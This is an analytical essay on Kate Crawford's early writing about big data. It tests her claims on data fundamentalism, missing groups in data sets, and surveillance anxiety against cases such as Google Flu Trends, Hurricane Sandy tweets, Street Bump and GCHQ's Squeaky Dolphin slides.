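# Kate Crawford's early essays on big data: "The Hidden Biases in Big Data" and "The Anxieties of Big Data"

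## The two essays and the belief they attack

Kate Crawford is an Australian scholar of media and technology. In 2013 she was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research New England and also held posts at the MIT Center for Civic Media and the University of New South Wales. That year and the next, she published two short essays for general readers about big data, meaning very large data sets, often by-products of phones, sensors and websites, and the methods people use to find patterns in them. "The Hidden Biases in Big Data" argues that large data sets leave people out. It appeared on the Harvard Business Review's blog on 1 April 2013, according to the bibliography *Recent Critiques of Big Data*. "The Anxieties of Big Data" argues that mass collection makes both the watchers and the watched anxious. It appeared in 2014 in The New Inquiry, an online magazine of cultural criticism, after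 Edward Snowden's leaked documents had made mass surveillance major news.

The Harvard Business Review essay topped the site's "Most Read" list within days, as Crawford's research group at Microsoft announced in Social Media Collective's *the hidden biases in big data* (2013). The announcement includes the essay's central statement: "Data and data sets are not objective; they are creations of human design." This account of her position is based on that announcement, an interview she gave at the time, reports of her talks and her May article for Foreign Policy (2013), rather than on the essay's full text.

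### From flood tweets to the Harvard Business Review

Crawford's doubts about big data began when she joined a team of social scientists tracking tweets about floods in the Australian state of Queensland, where record rain put large areas under water in December 2010 and January 2011. She told Microsoft's Rob Knies, in *Exploring the Biases of Big Data*, that most of the tweets came from Brisbane, the state capital, while smaller towns and rural areas suffered the worst damage and loss of life. The team could learn nothing from the tweets about people who had lost power and telephone lines, or who had never used Twitter.

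The team's data only partly support this story. For *#qldfloods and @QPSMedia*, a report that Crawford co-wrote, Bruns, Burgess and colleagues (2012) gathered more than 35,000 tweets with the main flood hashtag, sent by more than 15,500 users between 10 and 16 January 2011. On 11 and 12 January, users mentioned Brisbane three to four times as often as neighbouring Ipswich, and mentions of the upstream places hit by flash floods on 10 January declined. But the team counted the places people named, which need not be the places they tweeted from, and very few users attached a location to their tweets. Ipswich had less than a tenth of Brisbane's population, so it got more mentions per head. Brisbane was also badly hit, with some 30,000 properties partly flooded. Attention did centre on the big city, then, but the claim about where the tweets came from rests on Crawford's recollection. The report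 is also fairly upbeat about Twitter and recommends it to emergency services, whereas Crawford drew her sceptical lesson elsewhere.

She first drew it with danah boyd, a colleague at Microsoft Research who writes her name in lower case. The two presented a paper at an Oxford Internet Institute conference in mid-2011. Crawford told Knies that very few people were asking critical questions about big data at the time. The journal version, boyd and Crawford's *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012), already contains most of the argument she made to business readers a year later. It defines big data as a combination of technology, analysis and "mythology", meaning a widespread belief that large data sets give a higher form of knowledge "with the aura of truth, objectivity, and accuracy". The definition is slightly odd because it makes a mistaken belief part of the phenomenon, so a careful analyst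 who uses a huge data set without holding that belief meets only two of its three parts.

Their arguments against the mythology are more concrete. Before anyone analyses social media data, somebody has to "clean" it by judging which attributes to count and which to ignore. A big enough data set will also contain coincidental correlations. The paper's example is David Leinweber's demonstration that changes in the S&P 500 stock index tracked butter production in Bangladesh. A big data set is also not necessarily complete. In 2012 most researchers who studied Twitter worked from a feed of roughly ten percent or one percent of public tweets, and they did not know how the company chose them. Size can even be irrelevant, and boyd and Crawford praise a study that followed a single vault inspector at a hydroelectric company and learned things about how manual workers use information that no number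 of Facebook accounts would have revealed.

Crawford presented the argument to the data industry on 28 February 2013, in a 17-minute talk at the Strata Conference in Santa Clara, California, titled "Algorithmic Illusions: Hidden Biases of Big Data". The Harvard Business Review essay came out about a month later. In both, she wanted people to keep analysing large data sets but to combine that analysis with interviews, ethnography and other small studies, an approach she calls "data with depth".

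### What data fundamentalism means

Crawford opposes what she calls data fundamentalism, the belief that correlation always indicates causation and that massive data sets reflect objective truth. At a conference in Berkeley later in 2013, she described it more briefly as "the idea with larger data sets, we get closer to objective truth". Quentin Hardy reported the remark in the New York Times, and The Living Library's *Why Big Data Is Not Truth* quotes his report.

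The longer version combines two claims. The first, the correlation claim, is that if a pattern in the data predicts well enough, nobody needs to know what causes it. The second, the objectivity claim, is that a large enough collection of data shows the world as it is, free of anyone's choices or blind spots. A person can hold either claim without the other. A lender may know that its records cover only its own customers and still use them to predict defaults without caring about the causes. A census official may think a full count is objective and still want to know why the population is shrinking.

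The correlation claim also comes in two strengths, and much of the later quarrel depends on which one is meant. The stronger version, that correlation *always indicates* causation, is an elementary mistake that any statistics student learns to avoid. In the Foreign Policy article, which survives in an edited reprint as InvestSMART's *Who can we trust in the big-data future?*, Crawford describes a milder version, "that correlation is as good as causation". People had argued for this version in print.

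### The case for letting the numbers speak

Its boldest statement came from Chris Anderson, the editor in chief of Wired magazine. *The End of Theory* (Anderson, 2008) starts from the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Anderson argues that scientists had put up with wrong models because they had too little data to do without them. Google had done without models. It ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links, with no theory of why one page was better than another, and it matched advertisements to pages without knowing anything about either. Anderson wanted science to do the same. His best example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced the DNA in seawater and air in bulk and found thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other life. Venter could say almost nothing about how they looked or lived, only that each had a DNA sequence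 unlike any other in the database. Anderson concluded from this that "Correlation supersedes causation", and that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves".

Five years later Kenneth Cukier, data editor of *The Economist*, and Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, published a book on big data and adapted it for *Foreign Affairs*. The adaptation, *The Rise of Big Data*, describes three changes in how researchers use data. They can collect all the data, or nearly all ("n = all"), instead of drawing a sample. They can accept messy data, because quantity makes up for lost precision. In many cases they can stop looking for causes and settle for correlations.

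Each change has a supporting example. A random sample of several hundred voters predicts an election well, but it may contain only two or three single women under 30 with a degree, so a pollster who wants to know about them needs far more data. Google's translations, built on billions of web pages of uneven quality, were better than IBM's, which were built on a smaller and cleaner set of Canadian parliamentary transcripts. The delivery company UPS puts sensors on its vehicles and replaces a part when heat or vibration matches patterns that preceded earlier breakdowns, without knowing what is causing the part to fail.

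Their strongest example is probably from New York City, which received 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings and had 200 inspectors. Analysts in the mayor's office combined records on 900,000 buildings, from tax liens to rodent complaints, and looked for characteristics that correlated with serious fires over the past five years. With the resulting ranking, the share of inspectors' visits that led to orders to vacate rose from 13 percent to 70 percent. None of the characteristics in the database caused fires, but that didn't matter for deciding where to send an inspector.

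### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends made the correlation claim famous and later undermined it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks flu through patients' visits to doctors, but its figures arrive a week or two late. Google's engineers thought that searches might show an outbreak sooner. According to Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger, the engineers took the 50 million most common search terms from 2003 to 2008, compared each term's frequency with the CDC's past flu figures, and tested combinations of terms, running nearly half a billion calculations in all. They ended with 45 terms that together closely matched the official figures. They had no theory about which searches would work or why people made them.

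The system missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which struck outside the usual flu season. After Google revised the system, it began to overestimate. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In the winter of 2012–13, it predicted more than double the CDC's figure for the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, which Google had built it to predict. David Lazer and three co-authors explained the errors in *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in March 2014, and judged them largely avoidable.

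One cause of the errors was the way Google chose its search terms. It had fitted 50 million candidate terms to only 1,152 data points from the CDC, and with so many candidates and so little data, many terms will fit by chance. The engineers removed some of these by hand, such as terms about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu's. The remaining terms still tracked winter as well as flu, which would explain why the model missed an outbreak out of season. The other cause was probably a pair of changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had begun to suggest further searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes would prompt more flu searches from the same number of sick people. The usual explanation, a media scare, could account for part of one winter but hardly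 for two years of errors.

Lazer and his co-authors compared Google's flu estimates with a simple forecast based on the CDC's own delayed figures and the time of year. The simple forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.311, against 0.486 for Google's. It also relies on correlation and contains no theory of influenza, but it uses data that doctors and laboratories collect to measure flu. The result is therefore hard to read as a plain defeat for correlation. Combining the two sources reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did carry information that the official figures lacked. *Twitter* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues 2014), a reply to other researchers, adds that the system's problems are not inherent to big data.

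The episode does undermine the confidence that nobody needs to ask where a correlation comes from. Someone who had asked why people search for flu remedies would have had a reason to worry when Google changed what its search page suggested. The episode also counts against the claim by Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger that in this case "the sheer size of the data set more than compensated for its messiness". They concede that the system seems to have overestimated flu in December 2012 and attribute this to predictions being only probabilities, but that is too weak an explanation for errors that ran in the same direction nearly every week for two years. Crawford also cites the flu estimates in the InvestSMART reprint, just after a warning about Street Bump, Boston's app for finding potholes, and the neighbourhoods where few people own smartphones. The two cases are only loosely related, because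 the published diagnosis does not attribute the flu errors to people missing from the data.

### Did anybody hold this belief?

Soon after the Times report of the Berkeley talk, a technology policy site called the Disruptive Competition Project published a rebuttal titled *Why Nobody Said Big Data Is Truth*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, probably backs the site, though the post has no funding statement. The unnamed author accuses Crawford of attacking straw men, writing that every statistician knows data are biased and that this has never been a reason to stop doing statistics. The author also blames discrimination on the people who use data rather than on the data.

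The charge is half right about the correlation claim. Neither Anderson nor Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger believed that correlation always indicates causation. Anderson argued nearly the opposite, that science could do without causes. But that is the milder belief Crawford described in Foreign Policy, and Anderson stated it flatly.

Anderson may not have meant what he wrote. His article attributed to Peter Norvig, Google's research director, the line "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denies saying it and calls it silly. He reports that when he asked Anderson about the article later that summer, Anderson replied, "I was going for a reaction". Norvig objects that even the simplest use of data needs a theory. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000, predicting the next toss requires assuming that the future will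 resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't influence coins.

The belief's most quotable proponent may not have held it, but this helps the Disruptive Competition Project less than it might seem to, because an idea floated as a provocation can still be worth refuting if other people act on it. Readers took the Wired article literally. Within three days, a blogger at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy attacked it as a new low for the magazine, in CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008). The attitude also existed outside magazines. In mathbabe's *the rise of big data big brother* (2013), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil disputed the assumption that n can equal all and quoted a practitioner who wanted to let the data speak.

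"Fundamentalism" is a poor description of Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger's view. They write that "Big data helps answer what, not why, and often that's good enough", and they mean the "often", since they also call knowledge of causes desirable. They admit that collecting all the data may not always be possible. They also spend a page on misplaced trust in numbers, using US defense secretary Robert McNamara and his count of enemy dead in Vietnam as a warning. Crawford could have been fairer to them, since the reprint of her Foreign Policy article mentions none of this and quotes only a sentence of theirs about the benefits to society.

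The objectivity claim has a more surprising defender. Having said that nobody believes it, the author at Project DISCO goes on to explain that big data compensates for bias through larger and larger data sets: "the more you have, the closer to 'truth' you can get". This is almost word for word the idea that Crawford had called fundamentalism in Berkeley. It is also wrong as a general rule. When an analyst estimates an average from n independent records, the expected squared error has two parts:

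expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

Collecting more records reduces random error but not bias. Suppose that half the people in a city favour a plan, but 60 percent of the people in the data set do. With 1,000 records, chance typically moves the estimate by about 1.5 percentage points; with a million, it moves the estimate by about 0.05. The estimate is still about ten points too high, but the analyst is now very confident in it. Extra data help with bias only if they come from the people whom the first collection missed, or at least let the analyst work out who those people are.

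Crawford's real disagreement with Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger is also about data sets that leave subgroups out. The messiness they are willing to tolerate is mostly noise, such as misspelled searches and clumsy translations, which does tend to average out in a large collection. Their remedy for subgroups with too little data is to collect everything, which works when "everything" includes the subgroup.

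## Who is missing from large data sets

Crawford uses the term "signal problem" for what happens when data that supposedly covers "everything" leaves out a subgroup. The management scholar Michael Roberto quotes her definition from the Harvard Business Review essay in *Big Data Will Not Solve All Our Problems, May Mislead Us* (2013). She argues that many people think data mirrors society, although some communities send "little or no signal". In the InvestSMART reprint of her Foreign Policy article, she calls the resulting gaps "dark zones or shadows".

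Statisticians already had a similar concept, selection bias, which is the error that arises because the people in a data set differ from the people outside it. The two ideas overlap, but either can occur without the other. If a supermarket's loyalty scheme has no members in one poor district, but residents there buy as much milk as everyone else, the scheme's estimate of average milk consumption has no selection bias, yet the supermarket still knows nothing about the district. If angry customers everywhere write more reviews than contented ones, the average rating is biased even though no community is missing. Crawford's term suits decisions that officials make place by place, such as which street to repair, because an accurate city-wide average doesn't show the condition of a particular street. Selection bias is more useful for working out how large an error is.

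Her definition also groups "little" signal with "no" signal, though they need different treatment. An analyst who expects 1,000 records from a district and has only 100 can count each of them ten times. This method, called weighting, works if the 100 people resemble the 900 who are missing, but it can't be used for a district with no records.

### Whether size cures the bias

Project DISCO's answer to Crawford was that larger and larger data sets compensate for bias. They do if they grow until they contain everybody. How close to everybody they have to get is a harder question, and the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out an answer. An agency had asked him whether to trust a 5 percent survey sample or an administrative data set covering 80 percent of the population. He showed that the error in an average is always the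 product of three quantities:

error = (correlation between being recorded and the quantity measured) × √((1 − f)/f) × (standard deviation)

Here f is the share of the population in the data set. The standard deviation measures how much people differ; if they were all the same, one record would be enough. The middle term shrinks to zero as f approaches 1. The correlation measures whether people with higher values are more likely to be in the data. Only random sampling reliably keeps it very close to zero in a large population.

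Each person gets a marker, 1 if they are in the data set and 0 if not. The gap between the data set's average and the true average equals the covariance between the marker and the quantity measured, divided by f, the fraction of people in the data set. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the marker's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f). This is only algebra, so it holds however people got into the data set, as long as the recorded values are true.

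Suppose a city of one million people splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, and a data set contains 10,000 of them, with a correlation of 0.005 between answering yes and being included. The standard deviation for an even split is 0.5, so the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of about 400 people. Even a correlation this small means that the data include 1.05 percent of the yes side and 0.95 percent of the no side, or 5,250 people against 4,750. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would report 52.5 percent in favour, give or take one point, when the true figure is 50 percent.

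If the population grows to 230 million, roughly the number of eligible voters in the United States in 2016, and the share and the correlation stay the same, the data set has 2.3 million records. The error is still 2.5 points, but the analyst's reported margin of error falls below a tenth of a point. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The correlation of 0.005 is realistic, since he estimated it from a large survey of the 2016 presidential election, in which Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice. By his rough guess, all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign together reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, so combined they may have been no more accurate than one good poll of 400 people.

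Meng would partly agree that the remedy is to cover a larger share of the population. He compares a 1 percent survey with a 60 percent response rate to an administrative data set that covers 80 percent of the population. The correlation in the administrative data would have to be about 26 times the survey's before the survey became the better choice, so he is fairly comfortable trusting the larger data set. If it covers only half the population, the factor falls to 13 and he is no longer confident. Size therefore helps a good deal with tax or payroll records that include nearly everybody, but much less with Twitter, which only 16 percent of online American adults used, according to the survey Crawford cited in Foreign Policy.

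Meng's most useful result for Crawford's purposes is probably that nobody can estimate the correlation from the data set alone, because it contains only people who were recorded. The analyst needs an outside comparison, such as an election result. Weighting often reduces the error, but it rarely brings the correlation close to what random sampling achieves, because the analyst seldom knows each person's chance of being included.

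*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of Indian adults with the country's official count of first COVID-19 doses between May and September 2021. Both surveys overestimated uptake, but the larger one, with a median of 25,000 respondents, did so by more than the smaller one, with 2,700.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a similar study of American vaccination surveys, objects that Meng's correlation leaves out every source of survey error except biased sampling, and that it doesn't help anyone judge whether a survey is good for tracking trends. A survey that is ten points too high every week still shows when uptake is rising. Similarly, an emergency manager who wants to know which towns are worse off than others might still get the right ranking from a skewed data set.

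### Hurricane Sandy

Hurricane Sandy reached New Jersey on 29 October 2012 and left more than 8.5 million people without power, some of them for weeks. Crawford used it as an example in the Harvard Business Review essay. As Roberto summarises her argument, people sent many more tweets from Manhattan than from the places that suffered most, so judging by tweets alone, Manhattan would have seemed to be at the centre of the storm. In the worst-hit places, people's phone batteries ran out. People on the lowest incomes were also less likely to own a smartphone.

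Part of this problem is that Manhattan has a lot of people, so it produces a lot of tweets about anything. Dividing by population removes that effect. In *Nowcasting Disaster Damage*, Kryvasheyeu, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested whether the remaining differences matched the damage. They began with 52.55 million messages about the storm and related subjects. Fewer than 2 percent carried coordinates, so they added messages from users whose profiles named a recognisable place, which gave them 9.7 million located tweets from 2.2 million accounts. They measured damage by adding up federal grants to households and insurance claims.

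Across New Jersey's postal areas in the two weeks after landfall, the correlation between tweets per head and damage per head was 0.32 on Kendall's measure, 0.46 on Spearman's and nearly 0.5 on Pearson's. The first two compare rankings, while Pearson's compares amounts. Kendall's figure means that, of any two postal areas, the one with more damage per head also had more tweets per head about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. The paper's summary calls the relationship strong, but its results section calls it moderate, which seems more accurate. Using tweets to decide where to send relief would be risky, though they matched the damage better than Crawford's example would suggest.

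Two further results count against her argument. The correlation was weakest on the day of landfall, when people tweeted most, and it rose over the next two days. If flat batteries and power cuts had kept people in the worst-hit areas from tweeting, it should have fallen. Kryvasheyeu and colleagues suggest that everybody was tweeting about the storm that day, and that people in places it had spared then lost interest. When they divided by the number of Twitter users in each area instead of the number of residents, the correlations hardly changed, so differences in who had joined Twitter apparently did little to distort the ranking, at least in New Jersey.

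But the team dropped every postal area with no tweets on the topic, which left 517 areas for the word "sandy" and only 169 for "flooding". An area with no tweets may have escaped the storm, or it may have lost all contact with the outside world. Crawford was worried about the second possibility, so dropping these areas removes her worst cases from the test. The postal-area analysis also covered only New Jersey, so it omitted Manhattan and the flooded neighbourhoods of New York City. A coarser comparison of 34 counties in New Jersey and New York included the city's boroughs and gave similar correlations. But it treated all of Queens as one place, so the average could hide a badly flooded part of the borough.

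The city ordered everyone to leave Far Rockaway, a neighbourhood on a peninsula in Queens, because of Hurricane Sandy. In *Far far away in far rockaway*, Anderson, Kogan and colleagues (2016) report that some of the most affected areas were underrepresented in tweets about the storm. They followed 41 Far Rockaway residents through their tweets and found some who felt abandoned by the media, the city government and the relief effort. This supports Crawford more directly than any correlation, because people in a badly hit place were complaining at the time that nobody was paying attention. However, all 41 used Twitter, so the study provides no more information about their neighbours without phones than the larger studies do.

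### Street Bump

Street Bump, Boston's pothole app, used a phone's motion sensor to detect jolts as the owner drove, and sent their locations to the city. Crawford discussed the app in her Strata Conference talk, which CRN's *MIT Professor* reported the same day. She pointed out that smartphone ownership was higher in wealthier districts and lower among older people. She warned that if Boston used the app to decide which roads to fix, young and wealthy areas might get "more attention and resources" than areas with older residents.

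That was a forecast, but later versions of the story present it as fact. This began with CRN's report, which describes the app as having a major flaw and capturing data only from areas with many smartphones. Gent goes further in *Beware of the gaps in Big Data*, writing that the system "reported a disproportionate number of potholes in wealthier neighbourhoods", a result Crawford had not reported.

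A 2014 White House report on big data credited Boston with foreseeing the bias and giving the app first to road inspectors, who work in all parts of the city. In the InvestSMART reprint, Crawford also acknowledges that Boston's public servants made "concerted efforts" to address the gaps, and she directs her warning at less conscientious officials elsewhere.

Her forecast also depends on how a city uses the reports. The app records where people drive, which is often not where they live, and a commuter from a rich suburb may cross several poor districts on the way to work. A city also doesn't need thousands of observations to find a pothole. If officials rank streets by the number of jolts reported, the ranking will mostly reflect where smartphone owners drive. If they divide the jolts by the number of times a phone passed, they can compare a street with 20 passes fairly well with one that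 has 2,000. Like counting tweets per head, this correction doesn't help where there is no data, so officials still can't tell the condition of a street that no phone has passed.

The project mainly found badly set manhole covers, which jolt a car much as potholes do. Somebody had to find out what the cars were hitting, because better coverage would not have cleared up the confusion. The two are just as hard to tell apart in phone data from rich districts as in data from poor ones.

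Newer road surveys can work without volunteers. An agency can put cameras or sensors on its own vehicles, such as inspection vans or rubbish trucks, and send them down every street on a schedule. In Meng's formula, f is then close to 1, and it no longer matters who owns a phone. The agency has to pay for the equipment and still has to interpret the data, but for a city that wants to treat its districts equally, this is more dependable than recruiting a wider range of app users.

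### What data with depth would add

Crawford's remedy is in-depth data. She told Knies that small studies can supply the "depth, nuance, and context that big data often misses" and reach people whom large data sets leave out. In the Foreign Policy article, she says researchers should ask why people do things as well as how often. She cites Xerox's research centre, which hired the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, as evidence that technology companies saw the value of this early.

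In *Big Data Skepticism w/ Kate Crawford*, a 2013 episode of the podcast Data Stories, a host asked Crawford how to correct for Twitter's skew. She thought a representative sample was "extremely difficult" to get, because Twitter's users were few and tended to be young, white and affluent. An unknown share of the accounts were not people. She had seen a study of tweets that found people were saddest on Thursday nights, and wondered whether the bots were too. She preferred that researchers state plainly which groups a data set covers. That would prevent many bad headlines, but it would not show what the missing groups are like.

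Learning about people missing from the data requires finding them, and Crawford gives up too quickly on sampling as a way to do so. Twitter's users can't stand in for a city, but a survey team can pick addresses at random and knock on doors. In the worked example above, 400 randomly chosen people were as informative as 10,000 from the skewed data set, provided that most of those chosen agree to answer. Interviews and ethnography provide a different kind of information. The 41 people in Far Rockaway can explain what being ignored was like and what help they needed, but nobody can calculate from their tweets how many households lost power. Meng also wants analysts to give small, high-quality sources much more weight than their size suggests. But by quality he means how people got into the sample, and rich interviews with whoever was willing to talk may score badly on that. Crawford's "data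 with depth" covers both kinds of small study, and she offers no rule for what to do when a small study and a large one disagree.

Studying people in depth also takes a lot of time and labour. For a second study of Far Rockaway, *Sometimes da #beachlife ain't always da wave* (2018), Demuth, Morss and colleagues collected 15.9 million tweets containing words such as "sandy" and "hurricane". People seldom described their own risks and decisions in these tweets, and the tweets that did were hard to extract. So the team searched for accounts that mentioned the neighbourhood, found 307, and retrieved everything those people had posted over two weeks, about 144,000 tweets. Two of the researchers then read through them to work out who had been there, and identified 53 people. The study has eleven authors and came out more than five years after the storm.

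In return they learned things that a keyword count can't show. Many residents tweeted openly about the evacuation order but referred to the forecast only indirectly, and as the storm approached, they increasingly took their cues from the people and the weather around them. These findings could improve the wording of future warnings. *Mapping the data shadows of Hurricane Sandy* (2014) takes a less laborious middle course, combining maps of tweets with qualitative analysis of small subsets. None of this would have helped during the storm, when relief workers needed to treat silence from a low-lying neighbourhood as a reason to send someone there.

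Street Bump needed less qualitative research, because Boston had already found a practical solution to the coverage problem and a few people could look at the road surface to find out what caused the jolts. Interviews in the poorer districts might still have been worthwhile, because residents there may have cared less about potholes than about broken pavements or street lights, which the app was not built to detect.

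## The anxiety of the watchers and the watched

In *The Anxieties of Big Data*, published in The New Inquiry, Crawford defines surveillant anxiety as the fear that the data we shed every day reveal too much about us and may also misrepresent us. A shopper may worry both that her pharmacy purchases will expose a real illness and that medicine she bought for a neighbour will suggest one she doesn't have. Crawford argues that the watchers are anxious too. They fear that their data are never complete and that the volume hides the signals that matter. She traces this fear to data fundamentalism, because if more data always brings an analyst closer to the truth, no amount is ever enough.

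Her main evidence is a set of slides from a British intelligence agency and a report by a group of New York trend forecasters. She had already paired the two in a talk at MIT, which Whitacre (2014) listed that March in *Kate Crawford, "Squeaky Dolphin to Normcore"*.

### Squeaky Dolphin

Squeaky Dolphin was a pilot programme of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It tracked, in real time, which YouTube videos people watched, which web addresses they "liked" on Facebook and which Blogger pages they visited. GCHQ presented the programme at a top-secret conference in 2012, and Snowden later took the slides from the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart. NBC News' *Psychology A New Kind of SIGDEV* (2014) reproduces them. Sample slides cover interest in cricket in London, job vacancies in Lagos, and YouTube videos with tags such as "Bahrain" and "rally".

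The same slides introduce a Human Science Operations Cell that would draw on anthropology, psychology, sociology, history and other disciplines. Crawford calls the deck "an extraordinary testament to anxiety". She infers that agencies with enormous budgets had found big data insufficient and were grasping at other kinds of knowledge.

One slide supports her quite well. It lists "scalability" as an advantage of passive collection but also reads, "we don't have context!" However, it then offers "targeted enrichment" as the solution, which sounds more like promoting a method than admitting a weakness. The slide Crawford finds most telling reads "What can we tell?" and is half black. The slide just before it sets five personality traits beside four web browsers, so the presenter was probably asking what people's choice of browser reveals about their character. Crawford suggests that the black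 half may be a redaction for national security, but NBC says it made redactions to protect individuals, so it may just cover a name or a face.

GCHQ had another reason to want social scientists. Later slides are titled "Optimising Influence" and "Influence @ Scale", and one lists deception, obedience and magic among the topics of interest. The Intercept (2014) published a related GCHQ document that gives the cell's purpose as "online human intelligence" and "strategic influence and disruption". The tactics it describes include posting false material online to ruin a target's reputation. *Behavioural Science Support for JTRIG's Effects and Online HUMINT Operations* (Dhami, 2011), written a year before the conference, describes how behavioural science could help the GCHQ unit responsible for such work. An agency that wants to deceive people needs psychology however good its data are. This need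 probably explains the list of disciplines better than anxiety does, although GCHQ may have had both motives.

Crawford's reading is also in tension with her first essay. GCHQ proposed something close to the "data with depth" she recommended there, but she treats the proposal as a symptom of anxiety. She could reply that she wanted researchers to recognise the limits of their data, whereas GCHQ wanted to see past them, but she doesn't draw that distinction.

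The watchers' internal documents are a better source for their worries. The Intercept (2015) published about a dozen in which NSA staff discussed having too much data. "We are drowning in information," one analyst wrote in 2010. "And yet we know nothing. For sure." Another told a story about two people who buy melons for a dollar each, sell them for a dollar each, and wonder whether they need a bigger truck. The overload went back to at least 2004. The Intercept (2016) reported from the agency's internal newsletter that the NSA by then had 85 billion phone and online call records and too few linguists.

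British officials had similar worries. According to documents published by The Intercept (2016), they warned in 2010 that MI5, the domestic security service, collected significantly more than it could fully use and might miss "life-saving intelligence" it already had. A 2009 study found that PRESTON, a programme that intercepted the communications of people named on warrants, had gathered more than 5 million items in six months, and that nobody had viewed 97 percent of them.

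Some NSA staff did worry about volume, but Crawford combines two fears that lead to opposite decisions. An official who fears missing something collects more, while one who fears having too much data collects less or sets priorities, as several of the NSA's writers wanted. "Prioritization is key," one concluded. Others thought the agency was coping. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director until 2014, publicly defended collecting "the haystack" and sounded confident rather than anxious. The Star Tribune's *Documents portray an insatiable, unstoppable NSA* suggests a simpler motive: the agency eavesdropped on any foreign target of conceivable interest because it could, and officials didn't expect anyone to find out.

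### The Boston bombing and flight MH370

Crawford argues that analysts overlook small things more easily as the data get bigger. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning attacks, and a system flags 99 percent of them along with 1 percent of everybody else. It will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in a thousand will be correct. If the agency watches another 10 million people who include no plotters, the false alarms double and it catches nobody new. Knowing more about each person might reduce the false alarms, however, so this is an argument against watching more people but not necessarily against collecting more data about each suspect.

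Her first example is the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013, in which the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev killed three people. Despite direct tip-offs, she writes, "the data didn't set off the right red flags". Russian intelligence had warned the United States about Tamerlan in 2011. The FBI investigated him, found no links to terrorism and closed the case. Inspectors general later faulted the FBI for not making a "more thorough assessment", but did not conclude that this would have prevented the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report faults FBI work before Boston Marathon attack* (2014). They also found that the agencies had generally shared information properly, according to The Hill's *Justice report avoids faulting agencies for Boston bombing*.

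Russia had given the FBI Tamerlan Tsarnaev's name, so nobody had to find him by searching through masses of data. The inspectors wanted a closer look at this one man. Heavy caseloads might have cut the inquiry short, but the problem would then have been a lack of investigators' time rather than a pattern lost among billions of records.

The murder of the British soldier Lee Rigby in London a month after the Boston attack would have been a better example. MI5 already knew both killers but missed important signs, including records of one man's calls to a radical in Yemen and an online message about wanting to murder a soldier. The Intercept raises the possibility that MI5 missed them partly because it was overloaded, though it has no direct evidence.

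Crawford's other example, Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, doesn't fit the argument. The Boeing 777 disappeared in March 2014. Surveillance systems last fixed its position near the northern tip of Sumatra, six hours before its flight ended in the southern Indian Ocean. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final search report (ATSB (2017)), the searchers had "very limited data", mainly the aircraft's performance figures and records of its satellite communications, which nobody had intended for tracking aircraft. They later added studies of how debris drifts. The official search ended without finding the plane.

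MH370 shows what happens when there is too little data. Crawford is right that it reveals a "black hole" in what people record. But a regular signal giving the plane's position would have helped a great deal, so the case gives agencies a reason to collect more data.

### Normcore

Crawford illustrates the anxiety of the watched with the work of K-Hole, a group of trend forecasters who mix marketing, art and satire. Its report *Youth Mode* popularised the word "normcore" for a way of finding freedom "in being nothing special". People who had once tried to stand out would now try to fit in anywhere. The fashion press soon reduced this to a style of plain T-shirts, New Balance trainers and high-waisted jeans. Crawford thinks the original idea expressed the anxiety of a population that "wishes nothing more than to shed its own subjectivity". She argues that disappearing had become cool just as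 surveillance was making it almost impossible.

Crawford compares normcore with Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement that ran workshops on dressing like tourists to avoid police attention. The protesters had a specific reason to hide, and their clothes could plausibly help, but plain trainers do nothing to conceal a phone record. The passages Crawford quotes from K-Hole concern taste and consumer life, and she supplies the link with surveillance herself. K-Hole's readers may have just been tired of having to be original. Carrigan (2014), in *Normcore and the Anxieties of Big Data*, found her argument very important, but only "if one accepts her contention" about what normcore reflects. A trend report shows what forecasters thought would interest people, which is weak evidence of how a whole population feels.

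The New Inquiry also ran a reply, *"Surveillant anxiety" and exceptional conformity*, which accepts more of her reading but changes the conclusion. Once normcore became a fashion, its followers wanted to be noticed in the right way rather than to disappear. The reply also suggests that ideas like normcore make surveillance feel more complete than it probably is, at a time when the agencies can't process what they collect. If so, cultural criticism about surveillance, including Crawford's essay, could itself add to the anxiety.

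Crawford qualifies her claim about the whole population. She quotes Cat Smith, who writes about disability and fashion, on why "the look of nothing" is unavailable to people whom others already see as different. She also cites Virginia Eubanks's work with low-income Americans on welfare. Their electronic benefit cards record every purchase, and their neighbourhoods get more police scrutiny and more cameras. Eubanks's lesson, as Crawford puts it, is that anyone who wants to see the future of surveillance should look at poor communities. This seems the soundest part of the essay, and it weakens the normcore argument, since the most closely watched people are the least able to blend in.

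### What people did after Snowden

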